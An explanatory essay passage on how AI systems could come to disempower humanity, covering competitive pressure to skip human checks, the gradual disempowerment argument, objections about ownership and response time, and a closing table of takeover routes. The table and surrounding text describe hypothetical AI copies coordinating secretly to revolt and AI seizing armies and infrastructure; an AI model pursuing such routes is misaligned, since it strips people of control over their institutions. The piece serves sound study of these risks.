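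An AI system can win business without being more capable than the people it replaces. Epoch estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. If the engineer spends ten minutes checking GPT-5's work, the check costs $8 to $17, which is probably more than the work did. A firm that skips the check can undercut one that doesn't, unless mistakes are expensive. The surviving firms may then be those with the least human supervision, even if most managers would have preferred more.

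*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with other people who have AI assistants, and only later with autonomous systems. The competitive pressure would therefore begin with a colleague who delegates a little more to AI than everyone else does.

A firm with no employees still has owners, who receive its profits and can sell the firm or replace the model that runs it. If automated firms came to dominate the economy, their shareholders would become very rich, but humanity would lose control only if shareholders and governments could no longer direct what the firms did.

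### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how catastrophe might happen without a large capability gap. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without human work, and that this dependence disappears as AI replaces that work. Voters and customers also influence these systems deliberately, but the paper suggests that the dependence on human work may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

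In this account of gradual loss of control, no AI system has to seek power, and each may do exactly what its user asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional and as caused by many systems, whose competence may vary.

About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their influence over what firms produce. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before AI takes over the last of them. The warning may therefore come late, and voters could mistake the earlier rise in wages for proof that nothing was wrong.

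States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who knows this has to be careful. A government that taxed AI companies and kept order with AI police would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to. But oil states differ widely. Saudi Arabia's citizens are fairly prosperous but can't vote out their rulers. Norway, by contrast, is still a democracy, and it had a parliament and competing parties long before it found large oil fields in 1969. Strong institutions may therefore survive if they exist before the money arrives, though Norway's government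 still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could spread and develop an ideology among themselves, it could survive without human followers.

These changes may also undermine the remedies. If people lose their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

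### Who would own everything?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition among copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most people might still lose their influence, but a small number of owners and officials would keep theirs. According to the essay, it is hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, could lose power in this way if AI systems told them the truth, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal.

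Jan Kulveit replied in the discussion below the essay that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Legal title can also outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Another participant pointed out that British kings lost their power partly through violence. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. If AI systems had to take power from owners by force or threats, the gradual route would end in an ordinary takeover, and the usual doubts about whether they could win would apply.

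The essay seems right that this process is more likely to end in rule by a few people than in everyone losing power. Its author guesses that, if AI systems reliably do what people want, extreme concentration of power is about ten times as likely as universal disempowerment. Rule by a few would still be a catastrophe for the billions of people who owned nothing, but a different one from that in the takeover argument.

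The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) when humans were ever in control. This is a good objection to the view that humanity steers history according to a plan, but Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker claim that institutions have had to keep enough people alive and cooperative to function.

### Would a slow process leave time to respond?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could deal with the problem as it developed. They would understand it better by then and could use AI to help.

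Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. For example, people who lose their jobs organise, vote and sometimes riot. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ, so Europe might restrict what America allows. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a legal form for corporations run by AI, similarly relies on people keeping the power to vote and regulate AI.

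Hollywood writers won limits on AI in their contract, but the Luddites didn't stop the machines. Both groups had some leverage because employers still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to shrink, and they think a state with advanced AI could predict protests and break them up early. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and carried them out.

Plenty of warning doesn't guarantee a response. In 1974, scientists identified the threat that certain industrial gases posed to the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. Governments also signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions were higher thirty years later. The ozone problem was easier to solve because few companies made the gases and they could develop substitutes. There are also few leading AI developers, but giving up AI's profits and military advantages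 would be much harder than replacing those gases. The process also might not be very slow if AI research keeps accelerating.

### Different routes, different remedies

Gradual disempowerment is a different argument from the takeover argument, though a defender of the latter can switch to it when challenged about superintelligence. It doesn't support the claim that one superintelligent system could defeat everyone, and evidence against that claim hardly affects the case for gradual disempowerment.

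The remedies differ too. Limits on computing power would reduce the number of AI copies. Armies could keep human crews and separate chains of command. Wider share ownership would spread the income from automated firms but would not stop a conspiracy among the models running them. Training AI systems to obey their owners perfectly would prevent the revolt that Karnofsky imagines but would not remove the economic pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

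The table compares these routes with a takeover by a single superintelligence.

| Route | Size of gap needed | Abilities needed | Speed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence | Very large | Strategy, persuasion, technology and others that bring power | Possibly days or months | Intelligence can't replace experiments, resources and cooperation |
| Many human-level copies | None per copy, but a large advantage in total labour | Most work that people do on computers | Numbers grow over months or years, then a sudden revolt | The copies need a shared aim and secret coordination |
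| AI in charge of armies, laboratories and infrastructure | None | Competence at the jobs people hand over | Slow handover, then possibly a sudden seizure | People can divide command and keep the means to take it back |
| Automated firms | Small, and lower cost may be enough | Most of the work in a firm | Years | Owners keep legal title, and governments can tax or break up firms |
| Gradual disempowerment | Small, and lower cost may be enough | Nearly all work in the economy, government and culture | Years or decades | People have time to respond, and a few owners may keep control |
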